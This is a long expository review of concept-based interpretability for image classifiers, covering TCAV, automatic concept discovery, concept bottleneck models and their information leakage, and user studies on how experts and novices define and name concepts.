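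Here GPT-4o suggests the concepts instead of the user, and its suggestions are attributes that normally belong to the class. For example, it would be unlikely to mention ski trousers when describing a shovel. Elisha and colleagues warn that social biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations.

Discovered concepts also need names, unless the method began with words. In the astronaut example, a person looked at the crops and decided that they showed ski trousers. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the names in one of their figures as "our subjective interpretation". Fel and colleagues concede that hard-to-label concepts may themselves lead to confirmation bias, since a viewer can read an expected meaning into an unclear group of pictures.

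Software can suggest names, but someone still has to judge them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the program CLIP-Dissect to name six concepts from the basketball example, and picked the best of its top three suggestions for each. The names "balls" and "jerseys" matched their own descriptions. But the best suggestion was "rugby" for a concept they described as a man in a sports shirt, and "flexible" for one they described as limbs.

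### Can people read and name the results?

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the segments in a cluster belong together. They showed about 30 people sets of six images and asked them to find the one that didn't fit. Participants were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for concepts people had labelled by hand. Guessing would give about 17 per cent.

Agreeing on a name was harder. In a second experiment, 30 people described each concept in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". A model that relies on faces may behave differently from one that relies on whole people, so the choice of word affects what a reader concludes about the model.

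Fel and colleagues made the odd-one-out task harder by taking the intruder from another concept of the same class. Each question showed five crops, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The 36 participants with expertise in machine learning were right 70 per cent of the time, and the 37 laypeople 61 per cent. Splitting the concepts into smaller ones raised these figures to 75 and 67 per cent, but only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant. Laypeople could therefore see a pattern in most of the concepts, though they still missed about a third of the intruders after the split.

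In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of task with naming in a study of 72 people. Each participant answered 18 questions, half about the researchers' own method and half about a competing method, BotCL. Both methods learn concepts while training a new model, instead of finding them in a model that is already trained. Participants looked for an intruder among five images, chose an image to complete a set of four, and named a set in one or two words. They could also answer that there was no pattern.

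With the new method, people were up to 25 percentage points more accurate at finding intruders and up to 64 points more accurate at completing sets. The names they gave were also more alike, by up to 0.35 on a scale of similarity in meaning. These differences show that the choice of method strongly affects how easily people can read discovered concepts. But they are the largest gaps between two methods, and they don't measure how often people can name a discovered concept in general. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to inspect the concepts by hand.

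Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with ACE and another discovery method, MCD, in a study of 58 people. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and could choose up to three best matches, or none, from five concepts of the same class. They also said which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. The researchers used software to measure how similar the descriptions were in meaning.

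| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

People recognised only half of ACE's concepts, and their descriptions of the same concept were barely more alike than their descriptions of different concepts. The original ACE study reported a much more encouraging figure of 99 per cent, but its participants only had to notice that an image did not belong. ConEx did best, but its concepts started out as words from a language model, so it is less surprising that people could describe them.

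People can also understand a pattern without having a word for it. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues told 38 volunteers this before asking them to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable groups of ten pictures were. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the individual channels of the underlying network, but they did not have to name what they saw, so the ratings don't show whether they saw the same pattern.

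Each of FaCT's concepts appeared in two versions, one with the relevant part of every picture highlighted and one without. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for a concept that responded to curves. Some of the average gain may be due to chance, because the published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlighting, and very low scores tend to rise when other people rate the same thing.

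Huang and colleagues built ConceptExplainer, an interactive program that lets people without expertise in deep learning explore concepts found by an algorithm. They ran ACE on 143 ImageNet classes, which produced 1,211 concepts. These were too many to read as a plain list, so the program grouped similar ones. Ten people used the program in sessions that averaged 86 minutes. They sorted concepts into comprehensible and incomprehensible ones, compared classes that the model confused, and then explored freely.

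Participants understood most concepts at a glance and generally found the program easy to use. A few concepts had no consistent pattern, and some participants got stuck trying to make sense of them. Others understood a concept but not its score. One asked why the letters of the word "police" counted against the class "police van", which the program could not explain. Nine of the ten participants were graduate students in computer science, so the study provides little evidence of how a dermatologist would manage. None of these studies had domain experts interpret patterns that an algorithm had found in data from their own field.

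### Missing concepts and unnamed patterns

Supporters of automatic discovery acknowledge that it can return patterns nobody can name. Huang and colleagues see no easy way to avoid this, because automatic methods always produce some noise. Ghorbani and colleagues note that ACE is only as good as its segmentation and clustering, and above all its assumption that image segments with similar activations look similar. Supporters of user-defined concepts accept, as Yeh and colleagues did, that users may overlook the most important concept, but the concepts users define have names from the start.

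Discovery has a clear advantage when nobody yet suspects a problem. Some participants in the ConceptExplainer study noticed, without being asked, that pictures of real tigers were labeled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat. One of them had wondered why tiger stripes were among the concepts for that class. Someone who notices such a pattern can then collect their own examples of it and test it with TCAV.

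People can also correct what an algorithm finds. Huang and colleagues describe ConceptExtract, an earlier program designed for experts, which uses ACE to propose groups of segments and then lets a person refine and label them.

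## The case for building the concepts into the model

TCAV and the discovery methods both explain models that have already been trained. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) pointed out that it is hard to test whether such a model uses a particular concept. Even if a linear classifier finds a narrowed knee joint in a layer's activations, nobody can say how to change those activations to represent a wider joint without changing anything else they represent.

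Their alternative was to train a model that must first predict the concepts and then compute its answer from them alone. On this view, a concept explanation deserves trust only if the model has to use the concepts to reach its answer. Been Kim co-wrote the paper.

Koh and colleagues also found that concepts can be hard to recover after a model has been trained. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of an ordinary bird-recognition network got 9 per cent of the birds' attributes wrong, compared with 3 per cent for models trained to predict those attributes.

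### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and predicts a value for each concept on a fixed list. The second, f, receives only those values, written ĉ, and computes the answer ŷ:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

The concept values form the bottleneck, because anything in the X-ray that affects the answer has to pass through them. The part of the model that computes these values from the X-ray is a neural network, as hard to interpret as any other, but the part that computes the answer from them can be as simple as a weighted sum.

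Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to sort photographs of birds into 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Both models need training pictures that people have labelled with the concepts as well as the answer.

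There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, while f learns to compute the answer from people's labels and never sees g's predictions until the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adjust to g's usual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a combined error:

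(error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts)

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts. If λ is small, training may push the concept values away from people's labels whenever that improves the answer.

| Model | Typical error in the knee grade | Birds assigned to the wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
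| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the knees. On the birds it did cost some accuracy, and joint training recovered most of the loss.

### Correcting a concept

A user can overwrite a concept value and see how the answer changes. Suppose f computes the knee grade, from 0 to 3, as

1.5 × narrowing + 1.0 × bone spur + 0.5 × calcification

and that g gives an X-ray the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The grade is 1.35 + 0.80 + 0.05 = 2.2. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and recognises that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, so she replaces 0.8 with 0. The grade falls to 1.35 + 0 + 0.05 = 1.4, and the nearest whole grade changes from 2 to 1.

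Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist used the model, and the researchers acknowledged that only careful human studies could show whether a radiologist and a model do better together than either alone.

Corrections did not always help. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, inserting the true concept values slightly increased the error, because the model's own values no longer matched the concepts well.

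The design therefore ensures that the answer depends only on the named values, which a TCAV score cannot establish, and anyone can check how by changing one of them. It does not ensure that the value named "bone spur" measures bone spurs. Koh and colleagues suggested checking the predicted concepts against labels on pictures held back from training, but warned that a model relying on a spurious signal could pass if those pictures contained the same signal. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps to trace which pixels affected each concept value. They found that a model can predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the picture that don't show it.

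### Who chooses the concepts

Someone has to choose a bottleneck model's list of concepts before training starts. With TCAV, a doctor can add a concept at any time, but adding one to a bottleneck model means labelling the training data again and retraining. The doctor can correct the model's prediction for any concept on the list but cannot ask about a concept that is missing.

The knee list consists of signs that radiologists already use to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues thought their design was promising for tasks like this, where a profession has agreed on the relevant concepts. The bird list came from an existing dataset with unreliable labels, which Koh and colleagues cleaned up by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. The cleaned labels therefore describe the species rather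 than the bird in the photograph. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real-world datasets include any concept labels.

A suitable list of concepts can help protect a model from spurious signals. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto one kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63 per cent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model 48 per cent. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training images showed that attribute against several backgrounds. Koh and colleagues did not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection.

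Many newer methods use a language model to generate the list. *V2C-CBM* describes an early example in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, generated the concepts. Software then removed any that were too long, too similar to others, or unlikely to produce a strong response in CLIP, a program that scores how well a text matches a picture. Such filters miss many unsuitable concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) examined the filtered lists that three methods had used for the bird photographs. They found "a loud, high-pitched song", which no photograph can show, as well as "a trackpad or mouse" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is a property of minerals.

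The generated lists are also long. Debole and colleagues examined three, which had 370, 723 and at least 2,000 concepts, compared with 112 on the human list. They suspect that a longer list improves accuracy partly by letting more information through, whether or not the concepts mean anything. *AnyBottle* (2026) argues that large lists are harder to inspect. Its method starts with an empty list and adds one concept at a time, choosing whichever best accounts for the model's current mistakes.

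The concepts can also come from a trained model. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), an algorithm finds patterns inside an existing network, and a second AI model names them and marks which pictures show them. The researchers then train a bottleneck model using these labels. The concept names still depend on a machine. In MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, a researcher working on this kind of concept extraction conceded that uninterpretable models "still outperform ours".

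### How well machine-made labels match human ones

Even with a good list of concepts, a person or program must mark which training pictures show each one. Debole and colleagues gave three programs the human-written lists for three collections of pictures and compared the programs' labels with people's. Precision falls when a program marks concepts that people did not, and recall falls when it misses concepts that people marked.

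| Pictures | CLIP: precision / recall | Grounding DINO: precision / recall | LLaVA: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 53% / 58% | 97% / 90% | 92% / 66% |
| Celebrity faces | 58% / 65% | 56% / 54% | 69% / 67% |
| Computer-generated shapes | 32% / 30% | 18% / 64% | 13% / 13% |

The programs did worst on the simplest concepts, such as "red wall" and "cube shaped object". Debole and colleagues think this is because the artificial scenes look unlike the pictures the programs learned from. All three programs date from 2024 or earlier, and larger models might label better, though they would need more computing power. The comparison also treats the human labels as correct, although the bird labels were unreliable enough that Koh and colleagues cleaned them up.

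Poor labels need not reduce the accuracy of a model's final answers, so choosing a model by that accuracy can mean choosing one with much worse explanations. For the celebrity faces, the task was to predict each person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes. Three published methods that use machine-made labels scored between 0.97 and 0.99, slightly above the 0.95 of a model trained on human labels. But they scored between 0.32 and 0.41 on a measure of how accurately they predicted the attributes themselves, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on human labels.

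A domain expert may not have to label everything. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) used expert labels for a small part of the data and a statistical model to extend them to pictures that a vision-language model represents as similar. With expert labels on as little as 1 per cent of the pictures, their method predicted concepts more accurately than methods that used only machine-made labels. For a collection the size of Koh and colleagues' knee dataset, 1 per cent would be about 360 X-rays. The software can also identify the most uncertain labels so that the expert can provide those first.

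### How information leaks through the named values

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines a leaking bottleneck as one whose concept values carry information about the answer that the concept labels do not contain. Suppose the knee list leaves out calcification, although the grade depends on it. People label a bone spur as present or absent, but g produces a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as present. Because joint training rewards any change that makes the predicted grade more accurate, g can learn to give 0.9 to a spur with calcification and 0.7 to a spur without it, while f learns to treat the two numbers differently.

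Both numbers count as correct predictions of a spur, so concept accuracy stays high. A radiologist would read them as two predictions of a spur, one slightly less certain than the other. If she changed 0.7 to 0.9 because she was sure about the spur, she would also unknowingly give f the signal for calcification.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced this effect in an experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They generated artificial data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of the concepts were true. Then they left the third concept off the list. The first two concepts determine the answer when they agree. In the half of cases where they differ, the answer depends on the third, so a model given only the first two can do no better than chance.

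The researchers measured how often a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, counting ties as half. An ordinary network that received the true labels for the first two concepts scored 0.875, the score expected from guessing in half the cases. The jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999. It had only two concept values, so these must have also encoded the third concept. Each value predicted the third concept with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information.

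Leakage can also occur without joint training. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", but removed every four and five from the data. The correct label for both concepts was then always "no", so the labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. They first trained g on the concepts alone, then trained f to distinguish odd from even digits using g's values. The model was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, because g's values reflected how closely each digit resembled a four or a five.

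### Attempts to stop the leak

Training f independently, using only people's labels, prevents it from learning a code such as 0.7 and 0.9. The model is then less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. Rounding every value to yes or no also removes the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information about the pictures.

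One attempted fix gave the model a spare, unnamed value for the missing concept, but the model did not consistently use it for that concept, and the named values kept leaking information. Training the values to be uncorrelated also failed, because two uncorrelated values can still carry information about each other. This leakage resembles entanglement in a TCAV vector, but it affects the values from which the model computes its answer.

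Better labels don't reliably prevent leakage either. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues measured leakage on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model trained on human labels scored 0.10 for the birds and 0.41 for the faces. With machine-made labels, one method scored 0.92 on the faces, but another scored 0.42, about the same as the model with human labels. On the birds, the machine-labelled models showed almost no leakage. A low score may not mean the concepts are sound, however, because a model that gives poor answers tends to score low on this measure whatever its concepts contain.

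*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage more directly. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures, so that each picture has another picture's description, and retrain the model. If the model's answers depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10 per cent on a task with ten classes. Any higher accuracy is leakage. Their own design showed no sign of it in these tests. However, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, found that existing methods often fail to learn the intended concepts, even with several remedies combined.

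### A defence of some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, so concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice. A model confined to such a list will make avoidable mistakes, and few people will use it.

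Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is that the extra information makes up for what the list lacks:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here Y is the answer, X the input, C the named concepts and R the extra information. I measures how much information one variable gives about another when C is already known. The first condition is that R gives about as much information about Y as X does. The second is that each named concept is represented separately in the model, so that a user can correct it without affecting the rest. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for any error the model still makes when all the named concepts have their true values.

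The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict, independently trained model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 additional unnamed values and the new penalty identified 73.3 per cent and responded better to corrections. It predicted the named concepts almost as accurately as the strict model. On average, 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models. Without the penalty, the average fell to 2.0.

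This is good evidence that leakage need not make corrections useless, which had been one of the main objections to leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it sometimes does, as when several leaky models trained on the short list without the penalty barely responded to corrections.

The argument is weaker on what a user can learn from the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga holds that a partial explanation is still useful and that a strict model with an incomplete list offers nothing better. But the strict model's answer depends only on its 22 named values, while the other model's also depends on 500 unnamed ones. Espinosa Zarlenga regards the worry about spurious signals as legitimate but sets it aside as a problem for neural networks in general. That worry matters a great deal to a radiologist who suspects that a hospital tag is affecting the grade. In a strict, independently trained model, the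 tag could affect the grade only by distorting a named value such as "bone spur", which she could compare with the X-ray. In the other model, the tag could change the grade through the unnamed values while every named concept remained correct.

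## Can people without machine-learning training define a concept?

A radiologist who suspects that hospital tags affect how a trained model grades knee X-rays can test this with TCAV if she can show the software what a hospital tag is. Her medical training covers only some of the skills this requires.

It takes domain knowledge to see that the tag is worth testing. She may know, as an engineer probably wouldn't, that one hospital treats the most severe cases and tags every image it takes, so a model could use the tag as a shortcut.

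Collecting the examples requires knowledge of both medicine and machine learning. The tagged X-rays should vary as much as possible in everything except the tag, including the patients' ages, the severity of the arthritis and the machine that took the image. If they all come from the hospital with the severe cases, the vector may encode severe arthritis along with the tag. The radiologist can list the ways X-rays differ better than an engineer can, but she needs some grasp of machine learning to see why those differences matter. The linear classifier can use any difference between the two sets, even a slight one in brightness that doctors have learned to ignore.

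Choosing the negative set takes more machine-learning knowledge than choosing the positive set. Holiday photographs contain no hospital tags, but a classifier trained to separate them from tagged X-rays would mostly learn to tell X-rays from photographs. Untagged X-rays of similar knees would work much better.

The user also has to notice when the vector represents something other than the intended concept. Machine-learning training teaches people to expect this and check for it. But a radiologist may spot the mistake sooner than an engineer when shown the pictures that match the vector.

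### Novices preparing training pictures

In *Image-to-Text Translation for Interactive Image Recognition*, Kawabe and Sugano (2023) studied 20 people, recruited by a staffing agency, who had no knowledge of how machine learning works. Participants spent up to 20 minutes on each of four tasks, two of which involved detecting a broad category such as meat dishes, hand-held tools or people exercising. They received a short scenario and a collection of pictures, then chose and labelled training pictures, trained a model and looked at its output.

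In one version of the program, participants made up categories and assigned each picture to one. A tool detector, for example, needs only two categories, "tool" and "not a tool". In 16 of 20 attempts, participants instead used specific names such as "kangaroo" or "anchor". The pictures came in folders with such names, which may have encouraged this. In a second version, participants wrote a text label for each picture, and in 7 of 20 attempts they mentioned the broad category, with labels such as "Running is a sport".

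TCAV users are less likely to make this mistake, since the software needs only one set of examples with the concept and one without. But they could easily make another mistake. One participant building the meat detector deliberately chose brown pictures for meat and colourful pictures for everything else, to emphasise the difference. This might help a human pupil, but a classifier can separate such pictures by colour without learning anything about meat.

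Other participants worked out for themselves that examples should vary. One chose varied pictures within each category, and another mixed illustrations with photographs so that the model could handle both. However, three participants said they had put words they thought would help into their category names, although the wording had no effect on training. Kawabe and Sugano concluded that the main difficulty was understanding machine learning rather than the design of either program. They think domain experts might behave differently, but did not test any.

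### Letting software find the pictures

Software can do much of the work of collecting examples. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turns an idea such as "gourmet tuna" into an image classifier. The user types phrases for what the concept includes, such as seared tuna, and what it excludes, such as canned tuna. The software retrieves matching pictures from a collection of 100 million, and the user marks whether each of 100 pictures shows the concept. The software then trains a classifier, finds pictures the classifier is unsure about, and asks the user to mark another 100. After five such rounds, the user has marked 600 pictures.

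The excluded phrases help build the negative set because they retrieve pictures that resemble the concept but fall outside it. The software also adds 500,000 random pictures as negatives. The software is less helpful for noticing mistakes. A meat classifier that had learned to detect brown might label a chocolate cake as meat with high confidence, and nothing would then prompt the software to show the cake to the user.

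Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for one concept, which took 24 minutes on average. After about five minutes, the classifiers did at least 3 per cent better than a program that matched pictures to the concept's name, and by the end they did 16 per cent better. With the stronger of two underlying image models, the classifiers' average score was 0.76 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect.

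Stretcu and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label pictures using instructions the users had written. For the seven concepts that were hardest for the name-matching program, 600 labels from the user produced a better classifier than 3,000 from the crowd. The users' own judgements served as the correct answers, so the result shows that people know best what they mean. For an easier concept, hair colouring, the larger set of crowd labels eventually produced the better classifier.

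The volunteers did no machine-learning engineering in the study, but Stretcu and colleagues do not report whether they had any training in it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a user can define a concept without writing code, but weaker evidence that people without machine-learning training can define one.

### People who do not yet know what they mean

Agile Modeling works best if users have a clear concept from the start. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agile Deliberation* that even professionals often lack one. They interviewed five content moderators, who decide which images an online platform should allow, and analysed 20 definitions that moderators had written at work.

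The moderators usually began by breaking a complicated concept into parts and listing what each part included and excluded. For "beautiful images", they included city parks and excluded factories. Next they searched for borderline pictures, such as an industrial site turned into a park. Deciding whether these pictures fit the concept showed them what their definition had left open.

Finding borderline pictures was slow and frustrating, even for experts. Similarity search returned pictures that looked alike but weren't borderline. Language models could suggest searches, but their suggestions left out complications in real pictures, such as blurring, cropping and cluttered backgrounds.

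Wang and colleagues built software to help with both stages. A language model proposes things to include or exclude, and the user accepts or rejects each one. The software then shows small groups of pictures that are borderline for the same reason, such as salads with creamy dressing. The user labels them and can add a comment, for example that a light drizzle is acceptable. The language model drafts several revised definitions, and the software keeps the one that best fits all the user's labels so far.

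The researchers tested this on nine people from their own organisation, none of whom had worked as a moderator. Each took part in two 90-minute sessions, using the new software for one concept and manual searching and writing for the other. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", meaning images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Afterwards, participants labelled 200 test images.

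The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measured how well an AI model using each definition agreed with the person who wrote it.

| Concept and method | Name and short description only | Finished definition |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, new software | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, new software | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 |

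The software helped with both concepts, and participants rated their effort lower with it (3.1 compared with 4.7). When they worked by hand, they tried only about seven searches on average and often kept returning to one kind of borderline case. One participant said it was hard to think of pictures that would contradict a definition without knowing where its borderline was. With nine participants and two concepts, the size of the benefit is uncertain. An F1 score of 0.59 also indicates a lot of disagreement between the person and the model after 45 minutes of work on the definition.

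### Pathologists refining an image search

The most relevant evidence about domain experts comes from *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), by Cai, Reif and colleagues, including Been Kim. They built a search tool for pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Given a picture of prostate tissue, the tool finds similar pictures from earlier patients. Pathologists can use sliders to ask for more or less of a concept, such as fused glands, and each slider moves the search along a concept activation vector.

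Pathologists named the important concepts, and two of them marked which ones appeared in each of 100 pictures. The researchers then trained the vectors. Labelling enough pictures was not a great burden, because 20 labelled pictures gave a vector very similar to the one from the full set (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction).

Pathologists assumed that moving the "fused glands" slider down would bring up separate glands, but sometimes the results contained no glands at all. The software's results were reasonable given its negative sets, because a random picture without fused glands may have no glands. After the pathologists noticed the problem, researchers who understood the method fixed it by switching to relative CAVs, which use the opposite concept as the negative set.

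Two other pathologists rated how strongly each of four concepts was present in the results, without knowing which pictures came from the sliders. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without it. A third pathologist looked at the pictures for each vector and could name the concept for most of them. For fused glands, however, the pathologist also guessed three other concepts, two of which often occur with fused glands in real tissue. At its highest setting, the slider sometimes returned harmless tissue with small dots that only looked like fused glands.

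Twelve more pathologists used the finished tool on difficult prostate cases. They did not create any sliders, though many asked for additional concepts. But they could select a few search results as examples and ask for more like them, which is close to assembling a small concept set. They chose only about two pictures at a time, and these often contained several features. One pathologist realised that the searches were not improving because the chosen pictures all had a lot of stroma, the tissue that surrounds the glands, and solved the problem by switching to a slider.

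Encouragingly, the pathologist discovered without help that the examples shared an irrelevant feature, the stroma. But each change to the search produced new pictures that a pathologist could judge at a glance, whereas a TCAV score would not have revealed the stroma.

### From a concept classifier to an explanation

A good concept classifier does not by itself explain another model. Suppose a restaurant website uses a model to rank photos. A chef could use Agile Modeling to build a good classifier for gourmet tuna without learning anything about the ranking model. To explain the ranking, the chef would need to find the concept in the ranking model's activations, then test whether the ranking depends on it.

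Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, carried out both steps with their program ConceptExtract. Like ACE, it cuts pictures into patches and compares their activations. The user marks four or five patches that show a concept and as many that don't. A small network learns from the model's activations to find more, and the user corrects it over several rounds. The user can look for patches that this network misclassifies with high confidence, which could expose a rule such as "brown means meat". The program then computes TCAV scores for the finished concept.

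In one example, the concept "human face" mattered for the class "tench", a fish that people often hold up in photographs. In another, Zhao and colleagues examined a model that detects lost cargo on roads. They noticed that it missed objects in the shade of trees, defined the concept "shadow", and found that shadows influenced its predictions. When they added artificial shadows to the training pictures, the overlap between the cargo the model marked and the real cargo rose from 50.6 to 53.1 per cent. This small gain supports the explanation with evidence from outside TCAV.

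The researchers also found that a definition can fail through no fault of the user. When the network used the road model's activations, only about half of the 50 patches it rated most likely to show a dog actually showed one. When it used activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier, about 90 per cent did. The road model had learned to separate cargo, road and background, which requires little ability to tell dogs from other objects. A user who saw only the poor result might keep collecting better pictures of dogs without improving it.

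The studies tested different things, and ConceptExtract is the only one that used the concepts to explain another model:

| Study | Who defined the concepts | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Kawabe and Sugano | 20 people with no knowledge of machine learning | Training pictures, labels and the resulting models |
| Stretcu and colleagues | 14 volunteers, background in machine learning not reported | Whether a classifier agreed with its user |
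| Wang and colleagues | 9 people with no experience as moderators | Whether a classifier agreed with its user |
| Cai and colleagues | Pathologists, while researchers trained the vectors | Image search |
| Zhao and colleagues | The researchers, in worked examples | Explanations of other models |

ConceptExtract is intended for model developers. Apart from the researchers' own examples, the only evidence about its usefulness is feedback from one specialist with more than 15 years in computer vision, who watched a demonstration by video call. None of these studies had non-experts define a concept, use it to explain another model and check whether the explanation was right. The claim that TCAV needs little or no expertise has therefore not been tested directly.

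### Defining a concept in words

Users can have a language model generate examples instead of collecting them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes how persona vectors turn a written description of a character trait into a direction in a model's activations. The user might write "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A language model then writes pairs of instructions, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The software compares the model's activations for responses to the two kinds of instruction and extracts a direction, as TCAV does.

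Moving the activations further along this direction makes the trait stronger. The activations' position along it at the end of a prompt can also help predict how strongly the next response will show the trait.

The language model, rather than the user, now chooses the examples and negatives and has to keep other properties constant. If its instructions produce flattering responses that are also longer and more cheerful, the vector may encode length and cheerfulness too. A user who wrote only the description would not know this, but could discover much of it by reading the instructions and responses. Reading them takes no technical training, though the user has to think of asking for them.

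*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lets users search for a concept among features that sparse autoencoders have already found in Google's Gemma 2. There are about 426,000 features (16,384 for each of 26 layers), too many to read through. Each feature has a short description, which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote from passages that activate it. When the user types a concept, ConceptViz compares the user's words with these descriptions and suggests the layers and features closest in meaning.

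The search therefore matches the user's text with a feature's description, which may be wrong about the feature. In one example, a user searched for "plant" and found a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics", but it also responded strongly to a passage in which "plant" meant a factory. A second search found two features related to heroes. One responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so it seemed to cover characters from modern entertainment rather than heroes in general.

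ConceptViz helps users find such mismatches. It highlights passages where a feature is strongly active but the description doesn't fit, lets users test their own sentences, and shows how the model's output changes when they strengthen or weaken the feature. These checks require little mathematics, but users still have to choose a layer. One participant in the user study said that choosing one requires knowing that early layers tend to capture concrete patterns and later layers more abstract ones.

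That participant was better prepared than most people would be. Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. The students rated its ease of use at 4.6 out of 5, but the published results do not include how often they picked a suitable feature. Li and colleagues acknowledge that novices might have difficulties that this group did not. In the study of *KeySI* (2026), a program that lets people define concepts by keywords, four of the eight participants had no computer science background. But KeySI adjusts how software represents documents and does not explain a model's decisions.

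### One name, several boundaries

People who define a concept competently may still define it differently. In the Agile Modeling study, the user who built the "stop sign" classifier had self-driving cars in mind and accepted only real signs in traffic. That user rejected drawings, stickers and posters, though someone sorting clip art would have accepted the drawings.

The difference was much larger for healthy food. The model that received only the name and a short description accepted many of the test pictures. People who had used the new software judged an average of 33 per cent of those accepted pictures to be healthy food, compared with 73 per cent for people who had worked by hand, so the two groups applied the term to very different sets of pictures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how complex the participants' ideas of the concept were. The software may also have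 contributed, since people may become stricter after examining dozens of borderline pictures.

People also differ over which concepts a subject contains. In *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021), 12 people acting as experts on restaurant reviews each listed the topics they saw in the subject. The lists contained ten different topics in total, including ambience, price and location. Agreement between the lists was 0.58, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

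Trained professionals can still disagree about where a concept begins and ends. For their main study, Cai and colleagues chose prostate images that pathologists had already diagnosed differently. How much the glands have fused helps distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 cancer, but one participant said it was hard to draw an exact line between the two. Two pathologists could therefore build different concept sets for "fused glands" even if both were careful.

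People can use the same name for different concepts, which can mislead readers of the resulting explanation. Suppose two dietitians examine a model that recommends recipes, and one reports a high TCAV score for "healthy food" while the other reports a low one. Both may have computed their scores correctly but defined the concept differently, with only one of them including fruit juice and creamy salads. A reader who sees only the concept's name will probably assume it matches their own definition.

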